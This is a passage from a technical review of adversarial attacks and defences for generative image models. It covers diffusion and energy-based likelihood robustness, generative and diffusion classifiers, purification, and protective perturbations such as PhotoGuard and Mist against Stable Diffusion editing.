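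Random perturbations didn't carry over reliably either. On noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.2, they gave an FID of 68.0, better than the standard model's 102.7. At σ = 0.1, they gave 79.2, worse than the standard model's 58.1. So for photographs it mattered that the perturbations were adversarial.

### Perturbing the sampler instead of the image

Briglia and colleagues also attacked the process that generates images. At each attacked step, they calculate which small change to the half-finished image would most alter the model's next prediction. They then move every value by up to one standard deviation of the noise that belongs to that step. The strongest version takes 20 gradient steps and averages each gradient over five random draws. It produced these FIDs:

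| Share of sampling steps attacked | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.6 | 132.7 | 196.0 | 248.6 |
| Adversarial training | 25.9 | 61.2 | 100.2 | 132.6 |

The adversarially trained model did better throughout, though an FID above 100 means very poor images. An attack with a single gradient step did almost as much damage to the standard model, with an FID of 243.4 when it changed every step. Briglia and colleagues don't report a control with random changes of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the damage random changes would also have caused.

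With the single-step attack on a quarter of the steps, the adversarially trained model's FID was 19.3, slightly better than any adversarially trained model achieved without an attack (the clean row of the previous table). Perhaps the model had been trained on noisy images, or the extra noise restored some of the detail that the penalty had removed.

Arvinte and colleagues attacked a likelihood score by changing the input and measuring the resulting score, without altering the model's computation. A trajectory attack has no input image. The attacker instead changes intermediate results inside the sampler and judges the finished pictures. This requires control over the computer running the model, and anyone with that control could simply replace the output. Briglia and colleagues therefore present the attack as a tool for analysis rather than a practical threat.

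Robustness to trajectory attacks may not make likelihoods more stable, and could even make them less stable. In a diffusion model, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images is $-\hat n / b_t$, where $\hat n$ is the predicted noise and $b_t$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. If the denoiser is perfectly equivariant, moving a noisy image by $u$ changes this gradient by $-u/b_t^2$. The log-density around that image then curves like that of an isotropic Gaussian with standard deviation $b_t$. This is the sharpest downward curvature possible, because the added noise already has that width.

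The penalty therefore pulls the density towards narrow peaks, whereas adversarial training of a flow flattens it. This fits Briglia and colleagues' observation that their models' samples vary less. An adversarially trained diffusion model could be more vulnerable to likelihood-lowering attacks than a standard one. This is a conjecture, because the penalty is only part of the loss and Briglia and colleagues' experiments measure samples rather than likelihoods. Running Arvinte and colleagues' nearby attack on both models, with the sign reversed, would test it.

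### Energy-based models

Training an energy-based model by maximum likelihood already includes something like an attack. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, use the standard gradient of the NLL with respect to the weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{NLL} = \mathbb{E}_{x^+ \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x^- \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x^-)\big]$$

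Following this gradient downhill lowers the energy of real images x⁺ and raises the energy of the model's own samples x⁻. To draw those samples, they use Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

$$x^{k} = x^{k-1} - \tfrac{s}{2}\,\nabla_x E(x^{k-1}) + \omega, \qquad \omega \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s)$$

Without the noise ω, this search is a likelihood-raising attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Training then raises the energy wherever the search ended, much as a defender patches each weakness an attacker finds. Du and Mordatch compare the gradient to that of a Wasserstein GAN.

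Energy-based training only partly resembles Pope and colleagues' adversarial training, which perturbs real images to lower their likelihood and then trains the flow to raise it again. Energy-based training instead perturbs inputs to raise their likelihood and then trains the model to lower it, so it should help most against out-of-distribution inputs that an attacker has made to look probable. It does not directly keep the likelihood of a slightly altered photograph high.

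It also protects only the regions that the sampler reaches. Du and Mordatch start 95% of their sampling runs from stored earlier samples and the rest from uniform noise. They mention that very long runs produce oversaturated images, which suggests that an attacker who searches for long enough could also find low energies among such images.

They also limit the network's Lipschitz constant to keep training stable, which directly limits attacks. If the constant is K for pixels between 0 and 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels can change the log-likelihood by at most 1.74K nats. But the log-likelihoods of any two images can also differ by at most 55.4K nats. With K = 1, no image could score better than 7.97 bits per dimension, barely better than the uniform model. Matching Glow's clean average of 3.4 would require K to be at least 177.

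A small change in energy under attack means little on its own, so researchers should compare it with the spread of energies on clean images.

Several robustness tests of energy-based models measure classification accuracy. Du and Mordatch trained a model with a separate energy for each CIFAR-10 class and chose the class with the lowest energy. They report that it resisted 20 steps of PGD without adversarial training, but its accuracy on clean images was only 49.6%. Before classifying an image, they ran ten sampling steps starting from it, which could remove part of the perturbation. Their attack followed the gradients of the class energies and apparently ignored the sampling steps, so an attacker who optimized through those steps might do better.

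Any ordinary classifier can also serve as an energy-based model. If $f_y(x)$ is its output for class y before normalization, then

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

defines an energy for the image. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, credit Grathwohl and colleagues with this reinterpretation. They combine it with adversarial training and generate images by turning noise into a chosen class with an adversarial attack, then lowering the energy further. On CIFAR-10, this gave better FIDs than either a robust classifier or a joint energy-based model alone. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) likewise uses energy to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images at all. But better images do not show that the energy of a given photograph is stable under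 attack.

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested classifiers whose layers also send signals back to earlier layers until the network settles. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these classifiers were more robust than transformers and about as robust as adversarially trained networks, without losing accuracy on clean images. The long settling process could mask gradients, but this is less likely because the tests included attacks that use only queries. The energy in these networks describes the state of their units while they process an image, so the results are not evidence about the stability of a density over images.

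## How far findings on small image sets have held on larger ones

Nobody seems to have run the same likelihood attack on one kind of density model at several image sizes. The closest evidence comes from defences that use a density model to protect a classifier, because researchers have tried these on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### What small images allow, and what they change

Small images need little compute, so researchers can run attacks, repetitions and proofs that would be impractical on large ones. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around a single image, and Khan and Storkey trained 100 VAEs to study the effect of one weight. Condessa and Kolter's certified lower bound was close to the attacked score on MNIST but far below the clean score on CIFAR-10.

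Moving to larger images changes several things at once. As the Gaussian calculation showed, more dimensions make the worst direction much worse than a random one. The amount of training data per dimension can fall or rise. MNIST has 77 training images for each value in an image and CIFAR-10 has 16, while ImageNet has about 9 at 224 × 224 pixels but about 100 at 64 × 64. Researchers also switch to bigger networks and, because attacks become much slower, test fewer images with fewer attack steps.

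### One density for each digit

A generative classifier learns a density p(x | y) for each class y and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

If all classes are equally common, a generative classifier picks the one under which the image is most likely. Faint noise can make an ordinary network classify a 3 as an 8, but researchers hope the same noise will not make the 3 probable under a density model trained on 8s.

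Researchers score these classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the best attack found. Robust accuracy is only indirect evidence about the density, because the predicted class depends only on differences between the class likelihoods. With ten classes, a log-likelihood 14 nats above all the others gives 99.999% confidence. On a CIFAR-10 image, 14 nats is less than 0.007 bits per dimension, so an attacker can change the class while hardly changing any likelihood. Conversely, an attack that lowers all ten log-likelihoods by the same amount, even thousands of nats, leaves the class unchanged.

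Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one VAE for each digit. Because attackers can fool an encoder, they drop it at test time and search for the latent vector that best explains the image, first among 8,000 random ones and then by 50 gradient steps. The latent vector z* that best explained the clean image x is still available after an attack, and its decoded image G(z*) hasn't moved. With an ℓ2 budget of ε and pixel noise of standard deviation σ, the score for the correct digit therefore falls by at most

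$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|G(z^*) - x\|_2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This directly limits how far an approximate likelihood can fall, provided the search finds a latent vector at least as good as z*. Together with a similar limit on how far the other digits' scores can rise, it guarantees that ℓ2 changes of up to 0.69, on average, will not alter the classification. The best attacks that Schott and colleagues found needed a median change of 2.3.

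The table shows robust accuracy under all the attacks combined. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every model classified at least 98.5% of clean digits correctly. "Rounded" means the model first sets every pixel to pure black or white.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Ordinary, rounded | Adversarially trained network | One VAE per digit | One VAE per digit, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
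| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| 12 pixels, any change | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Nearly all the VAEs' robustness to the ℓ∞ attack comes from rounding pixels to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so a change of 0.3 can't push them past the threshold of 0.5. Rounding alone raises an ordinary network's accuracy under this attack from 0% to 64%. Photographs have no such gap between dark and bright pixels, so this benefit can't carry over to them.

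Rounding reduces robustness to ℓ2 attacks, so it doesn't explain the model's robustness to them. That robustness depends on the densities, but it may be overestimated, because Schott and colleagues could not compute gradients through the search and had to estimate them numerically. They also added attacks that need no gradients. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the approach classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

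### Why photographs are harder

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tried the same idea with a version of Glow with one density per class. On CIFAR-10, training for likelihood alone gave 56.8% accuracy. They explain that knowing the class can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, of the roughly 10,700 bits needed to encode an image, so learning it barely improves the likelihood. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83–84%.

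They then looked for images that the model misclassifies but still assigns a high enough likelihood to accept. The changes to each image were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. A gradient attack that targeted both the class and the likelihood succeeded on 14% to 17% of MNIST digits and 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 photographs. They also used the boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while the model still gives the wrong answer. This attack succeeded on all of the photographs and none of the digits.

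The failure on digits is misleading, however, because a simpler boundary attack that ignored the likelihood produced undetected errors on 36% to 43% of digits within the same budget, and the more elaborate attack missed these. The two data sets do differ, but by less than the results of 0% and 100% imply. If Fetaya and colleagues had used only the gradient attack, CIFAR-10 would have looked safer than MNIST.

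They attribute this to the boundary attack having to pass between two real images. To test it, they blended pairs of images from different classes and scored the blends. Only 0.5% of the MNIST pairs stayed above the likelihood threshold throughout the blend, compared with all of the CIFAR-10 pairs. The CIFAR-10 blends were on average slightly more likely than the photographs. Blending lowers contrast, and Nalisnick and colleagues had already linked lower contrast to higher likelihoods.

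To find out which property of CIFAR-10 matters, the researchers replaced the black background of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping the image size and the ten digits the same. The model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but its NLL rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension, and blends now behaved as they did on CIFAR-10. The change must therefore come from the added detail unrelated to the class, not from the number of dimensions or the difficulty of the classes. This is the best-controlled evidence on why a finding from MNIST failed to carry over, although it concerns blends and not attacks on the new images.

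Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a nearly perfect density does not guarantee robust classification. In their example, almost all of class A lies in a thin shell around a ball, and the rest lies inside the ball. Class B lies farther out, except for an even smaller share inside the ball. The model matches B's density exactly but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell.

In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 fills only about 10^−127 of a ball of radius 1.1, so the model puts almost none of A inside the smaller ball. If the true shares inside are 10^−6 for A and 10^−9 for B, the KL divergence from the data to the model is below 0.0002 nats, yet an attacker can make the model confidently choose B by moving any point of A from the shell inwards by at most 0.1. This works on about half of all data. The log-density is much less wrong, rising by 272 nats instead of 279.

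### Diffusion classifiers

Better density models have since made the idea work much better on CIFAR-10. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to an image and measure how well a diffusion model predicts that noise when told each class in turn. The average error, weighted over all noise levels, stands in for the negative ELBO, and the class with the smallest error wins. They tested 512 images:

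| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint energy-based model | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximization | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The score-based classifier in the first row also uses a diffusion-type model, but it computes the likelihood by integration instead of using the ELBO. Its complete failure shows that a good density model and Bayes' rule are not enough for robustness.

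Likelihood maximization, in the last row, changes the input before classifying it. Over five steps, it can move each value by up to 8 grey levels towards a higher ELBO, so the defender uses the same method as a likelihood-raising attack. Attacking this defence with exact gradients requires differentiating through all five steps, which took too much memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which computes gradients as if the steps left the input unchanged. With a single step they could compare both methods, and robust accuracy was almost the same, 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with BPDA. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the methods would also agree with five steps.

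Randomness may also help the defence. Likelihood maximization in front of an ordinary classifier gave 71.7% robust accuracy when each step used one random noise level, but 2.3% when each step used all of them. The same switch lowered robust accuracy only from 80.1% to 73.2% in front of an earlier version of the diffusion classifier, so most of the robustness there can't come from randomness.

They also calculate that an optimal diffusion classifier would reach 100%. But that model has memorized the test images and their labels, so an attacked image is still closest to its original. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that accurate densities in general make classifiers robust.

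Proofs give firmer evidence of robustness to smaller changes. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) certifies over 80% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ2 changes below 0.25 and over 70% against those below 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by 2.3 grey levels. The certificates guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, but they don't limit how much the likelihood can change.

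Computation time is the main obstacle to testing the diffusion classifier on larger data sets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) points out that the computation grows with the number of classes, which makes full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. The classifier needs about 10 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would need about 16 minutes even if the images were no larger, and 100 attack steps would take more than a day. Chen and colleagues' faster version predicts the noise for all classes at once and takes 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, including likelihood maximization.

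Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train a small ordinary classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) reports 46.3% accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD, but doesn't state the perturbation budget. This figure may overstate robustness, because one of the paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 81% both on clean images and under ten steps of PGD, but 4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. A classifier built on features also doesn't use the model's density, so even a solid ImageNet result would be weak evidence about likelihoods.

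### Detecting and purifying attacked images

Other defences keep an ordinary classifier and use a density estimate to screen its inputs. Kernel-density detection places a small Gaussian around each training image's position in the classifier's feature space and flags inputs where the sum of these Gaussians is low. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and found kernel-density detection weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The *PixelDefend* detector failed even on CIFAR-10 when Uesato and colleagues included PixelCNN's likelihood in the attack.

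*PixelDefend* also purifies images, changing their pixels to make them more likely before they are classified. Schott and colleagues list it among several such defences that proved ineffective in later tests. They explain that the classifier itself is as fragile as before, and that many attacked images already look like normal data.

DiffPure does the same with a diffusion model, adding noise to the image and then removing it. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace how its reported robustness fell. The original paper reported 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, using approximate gradients. Two later groups used stronger attacks and got about 46%, and Chen and colleagues got 44.5%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) used exact gradients to reduce the robustness of a purifier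 based on a continuous diffusion model to 41.8%.

Stronger attacks don't always lower robust accuracy. The same paper reports the first attack with full gradients on an energy-based defence, under which robust accuracy was 53.5%, comparable to the earlier result.

The remaining dispute is about randomness. Purification uses fresh noise each time, so the attacker optimizes against one set of draws and faces another. Liu and Wei compared this with a test in which the attacker knows the draws:

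| Noise during the attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh draws, gradients averaged over several | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| The same draws as in the final test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

They count only the last row as genuine robustness and treat the rest as masked gradients. The last row is also more relevant to density models, because a likelihood does not depend on random draws. The noise arguably still protects users, since real attackers don't know the draws in advance, but only if those attackers can't try again. On ImageNet, the attacks used BPDA, so 29.5% may still be too high. The large fall appeared on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so this finding carried over to the larger data set.

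Liu and Wei's measurements also show that the link to the density is indirect. On CIFAR-10, purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the ℓ2 distance from 1.1 to 3.6. With the noise fixed, however, it mapped slightly different inputs to nearly the same output, shrinking a neighbourhood's radius from 1.0 to 0.24. Across several samplers and noise levels, robust accuracy was higher when this shrinkage was stronger. The FID between purified and clean images did not consistently predict robustness.

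More noise can raise reported robustness in two ways, by shrinking the neighbourhood around each image and by misleading the attacker. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add more noise than earlier purifiers and report 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. They say the result doesn't depend on masked gradients, but they also expect the noise to mislead attackers who know the model. Repeating the attack with the noise draws known to the attacker would show how much each effect contributes.

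Certified purification avoids the dispute because its proof covers every attack that changes the image by no more than a set amount. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) adds noise to many copies of an image, denoises them with a diffusion model, classifies each with an ordinary classifier and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the result is guaranteed not to change under any sufficiently small ℓ2 change to the image. The paper reports the best certified ℓ2 robustness of its time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is the clearest case of a positive result that held on large images, but it again certifies only the predicted class.

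### Harder data or a weak first attack

When robustness disappears in a later paper, the data may be harder or the first attack may have been too weak. The cause is easy to identify if only the data or only the attack changed. On CIFAR-10, where the *PixelDefend* detector and DiffPure had both first succeeded, stronger attacks with the same budget defeated the detector and cut DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than a third. These failures were therefore due to weak first attacks rather than a move to larger images.

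Training one VAE per digit failed as an approach on CIFAR-10 because the data was harder, since accuracy was already poor on clean photographs. In Fetaya and colleagues' experiments, both the data and the choice of attack affected the results. Photographs were easier to attack than simpler images, but this showed up only under the boundary attack.

Comparing robust accuracy across data sets also requires knowing the attack budget, which limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value. Mądry and colleagues' best networks reached 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST but only about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so the percentages understate the difference in robustness. On ImageNet, researchers usually use half the CIFAR-10 budget. Similar percentages on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore don't mean that a defence works equally well on both.

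### Larger models and more data

A scaling study would ideally vary one size at a time, such as model capacity or the number of training examples. Most of the evidence for images concerns classifiers. Mądry and colleagues found that a network's capacity matters for its robustness. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, that learning to resist attacks takes more examples than ordinary learning. We can't infer from either result how a density model's sensitivity changes with size, because larger models could represent the true density better or fit sharper errors between the training images. Serrà and colleagues' larger Glow models were better at detecting house numbers with the complexity-corrected score, but they were not tested against adversarial attacks.

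Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not enough to predict results on larger image sets. The two sets differ in contrast, background and data per dimension as well as in dimension, so a difference in results can't be attributed to dimension alone. Even a clean comparison of two sizes can't show whether a trend levels off.

ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels would be a better starting point, because its images have as many values as CIFAR-10's and it has about 25 times as many training images. Researchers could train the same flow on subsets of different sizes and attack each model with the same ℓ∞ budget. Repeating this at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels would separate the effect of image size from the effect of the amount of data. They would have to report how much the attack changes the log-likelihood, alongside the change from random noise of the same size, since robust accuracy could stay constant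 while the densities became much less stable.

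## Attacks on large image generators

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion give users images but not likelihoods, so most attacks on them try to spoil the images. Many come from people who want to stop others from editing their photographs or imitating their paintings. They add faint noise to an image before publishing it, hoping that a generator will produce something useless from it. The image's owner is technically the attacker, and the person editing the image wants the model to be robust.

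### What a text-to-image model adds

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. An encoder E compresses a 512 × 512 image from 786,432 colour values to a latent code z of 16,384 numbers. A diffusion model works on these codes, and a decoder turns the resulting code into an image. The model's density is therefore over codes. If the decoder adds no noise, the model has no density over images, for the same reason that a GAN has none.

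The encoder and decoder form a VAE, so one could in principle compute an ELBO for an image. The diffusion model supplies only the prior term, log p(z). The reconstruction term, log p(x | z), needs a noise level for the pixels, and training may not provide a meaningful one. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* that such autoencoders typically learn from a measure of perceptual similarity and a GAN-style discriminator. If the researcher has to pick the noise level, the bound depends heavily on that choice.

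A text encoder turns the prompt c into vectors that the denoiser receives at every step. Most samplers also exaggerate the prompt's effect through guidance. They run the denoiser with and without the prompt and combine the two noise estimates:

$$\tilde n = \hat n(z_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\hat n(z_t, c) - \hat n(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

With w = 1 this is the ordinary conditional model, but a common setting is about 7.5. Suppose that in one dimension the codes of all images have mean 0 and variance 1, and the codes of images that fit the prompt have mean 1 and variance 0.5. With w = 7.5, the guided estimate at the lowest noise level matches a Gaussian with mean 1.76 and variance 0.12. At higher noise levels it doesn't match noisier versions of that Gaussian, so the samples follow yet another distribution. So even an exact value of log p(z | c) would not be the log-density of the pictures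 users receive.

SDEdit, the simplest method for editing an existing image, adds noise to the image or its latent code and denoises it under a new prompt. An attacker can perturb the input image.

### Attacking the image encoder

PhotoGuard, the method that Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed, comes in two versions. AdvDM, from *Adversarial Example Does Good*, targets the denoiser's training loss, and Mist, by Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combines that loss with an attack on the encoder:

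$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PhotoGuard, encoder:}\quad & \min_\delta\ \|E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2\\
\text{PhotoGuard, whole process:}\quad & \min_\delta\ \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2\\
\text{AdvDM:}\quad & \max_\delta\ L(x+\delta), \quad L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\|\hat n(z_t,t) - n\|_2^2\\
\text{Mist:}\quad & \max_\delta\ w\,L(x+\delta) - \|E(x+\delta) - E(y)\|_2
\end{aligned}$$

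Here f is the complete editing process, z_t is a noisy version of the attacked image's code, y is a target image, and w in the last line is a weight unrelated to guidance. All three methods use PGD under an ℓ∞ budget.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack is nearly the same as matching a target image's latent code in a small VAE. The two attacks optimize for the same perturbation if the encoder outputs the same standard deviation for the attacked image and the target. In PhotoGuard, the target is usually a plain grey image, and success is judged by the edited picture rather than the reconstruction.

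Guo and colleagues instead push the encoder's output towards a Gaussian centred on zero, which carries no information about the image. If that Gaussian has variance 1, the attack reduces the KL term of the ELBO, which improves that part of the bound even though the image's content is lost. The attack needs only the encoder, which has 3.39% of the model's parameters. It can also transfer to related generators, because the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5.

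Attacking the whole process is more powerful but requires gradients through repeated denoising steps. Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, so they used only a few steps. They compared 60 edits of protected images with edits of the originals. SSIM, the single-resolution version of MS-SSIM, was 0.75 after uniform random noise, 0.58 after the encoder attack and 0.50 after the attack on the whole process. In one example, they edited a photograph of two men with a prompt about a wedding. The edit still added wedding suits after the encoder attack, but not after the attack on the whole process.

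AdvDM's tests used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for an object or style from a few images and then uses it in prompts. On LSUN aeroplanes, a budget of 2 grey levels left the FID of the generated images at 54 but cut their precision (the share that resemble the source images by a classifier's features) from 0.66 to 0.30. At 8 grey levels, FID was 186 and precision was 0.04. Raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 1,000 increased this FID to 212, so the attack had not converged at 40 steps.

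Liang and Wu compared attacks on the encoder and the denoiser at 17 grey levels, using Van Gogh paintings. They tested textual inversion, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and DreamBooth, which retrains much of the generator on the new images. The table gives precision, so low values mean the protection worked. "Cropped" means they cut off the borders and enlarged the rest before learning from it.

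| Attack | Textual inversion | cropped | DreamBooth | cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoiser | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Both (w = 10,000) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The denoiser attack worked better than the encoder attack when the denoiser stayed fixed, but worse when DreamBooth retrained it, probably because such training usually leaves the encoder unchanged. Each figure comes from only 50 generated images, so small differences are unreliable.

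### Whether the encoder is to blame

In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) noticed that researchers had tested these attacks only on latent models. Xue and Chen applied the attacks to diffusion models that work directly on pixels. The table shows how much the FID of SDEdit results rose when the attack maximized the denoising loss.

| Model | Works on | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
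| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | codes | +70 | +134 | +181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | codes | +68 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT (ImageNet) | codes | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion (ImageNet) | pixels | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | +2 | −3 | +1 |

The comparison between the two ImageNet models is the fairest, although their networks also differ. The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is less informative because that stage also receives a small copy of the image, which Xue and Chen did not attack.

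They attribute the difference to the encoder, citing earlier measurements in which the code changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels. The exact ratio depends on how the codes are scaled. They add that a pixel-space denoiser has learned to handle Gaussian noise, which mixes with the perturbation.

Mixing the image with noise does not hide the perturbation, though. When a 256 × 256 image with pixels from −1 to 1 is mixed with noise at equal weight, a perturbation of 16 grey levels is only an eighth of the noise's standard deviation in each value. But over all 196,608 values it shifts the image by about 56 standard deviations in the direction of δ. Anyone who knew that direction could easily detect the perturbation, so the robustness must come from how the network responds.

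There is also a problem with maximizing the denoising loss in pixel space. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, the noisy image is $a_t(x+\delta) + b_t n$. If the network removes the perturbation perfectly and recovers x, its noise estimate must be $n + a_t\delta/b_t$, and the loss is

$$\big\|\hat n - n\big\|_2^2 = \frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

If the network keeps the perturbation and estimates n exactly, the loss is zero. The attack can therefore score well by finding perturbations that the network removes, which have no effect on the edited picture. This flaw in the objective may partly explain the table's results. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's whole-process attack, which lacks this flaw, and report that it failed too. That failure is better evidence of robustness, though they support it with example images instead of a table.

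#### Later tests of the claim

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) supports the encoder explanation. In small experiments, PGD applied directly to latent codes was much less effective than PGD that used the encoder's gradients. But a perturbation budget for latent codes has no obvious equivalent in grey levels, so the size of this difference is hard to interpret.

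*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks on several pixel-space models, including DeepFloyd IF. The attack adds noise to the clean and attacked images, runs the denoiser on both, and maximizes the difference between their features in the middle of the network. Because the objective uses these internal features, it avoids the problem with the denoising loss. To keep the attacked image natural, the method searches through the codes of a separate VAE and decodes each candidate into an image.

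The two results are compatible because the attacks limit changes to the image differently. Shih and colleagues limit a perceptual distance, measured with another network's features, but not the change to each pixel. Their attack shows that pixel-space models are vulnerable to some changes that look small, while Xue and Chen's results concern changes of up to 16 grey levels per pixel. Encoding and decoding an image with a VAE changes it slightly even without an attack, so a useful control would be to edit an image after this round trip alone.

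Recent editors may have weak points other than the encoder. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes DeContext, a protection for transformer-based editors that targets the attention layers through which the source image influences the edited one. Such an attack can succeed even if the encoder is robust, so the encoder explanation applies best to models like Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

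### How durable the perturbations are

After a protected image is posted online, people compress it, crop it and load it into new models. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that JPEG compression could undo PhotoGuard's encoder attack. But Xue and Chen used the same compression quality, 65%, and found that it did little to weaken the protection. Edits of unprotected images had an FID of 166. PhotoGuard raised this to 375, and compression lowered it only to 359.

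Perturbation strength may explain much of the disagreement, as Xue and Chen's test used perturbations of 16 grey levels. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that stronger perturbations survive JPEG better but leave the image visibly noisy, so it puts the perturbation into the frequency coefficients that JPEG stores.

Diffusion models are a greater threat to these protections. Xue and Chen purified images with DeepFloyd IF, the pixel-space model they had failed to attack. For images protected by AdvDM, this lowered FID from 297 to 161, slightly better than the FID for unprotected images. Of the purifiers they tested, it was the most effective against every protection. A purifier based on a latent model gave an FID of 300 for the same images, because perturbations made on one latent model also affected others.

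A low FID shows that edits look normal as a group, but purification may still have removed details from individual images. It also doesn't show how long newer protections will last. Shih and colleagues report that their perturbations survived JPEG compression, cropping and purification by a latent model. A purifier that works on pixels would be a harder test.

The protector also has to guess which model someone will use. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that most of the strongest image editors are available only through an interface that hides their weights. PGD then has to run on a different model, and the protection depends on how well the perturbation transfers to the editor. It helps if the two models share an encoder, but a new model that uses a different encoder or works directly on pixels could make the protection on already published images useless.

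### Changing the prompt

Text has no edit as small as changing a pixel by one grey level. Replacing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and a good model should then draw something else, whereas a misspelling of "cat" should change the image little. An attack on the prompt therefore needs a limit on the number of characters or words changed and another on the change in meaning. The excess drop solves the same problem for densities, but for prompts a person has to judge how much the correct output should change.

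The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes untargeted and targeted attacks by Zhuang and colleagues that never query the image generator. The attacker looks for the most influential dimensions of the text embedding and changes the prompt to affect them. If these attacks succeed, they show that part of the weakness is in the text encoder, much as PhotoGuard's encoder attack does for the image encoder.

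Guidance can amplify such a weakness. If a misspelling changes the conditional noise estimate by Δ at one step, the guided estimate at that step changes by wΔ, or 7.5Δ at the common setting. The effect on the final picture can be larger or smaller because later steps respond to the change.

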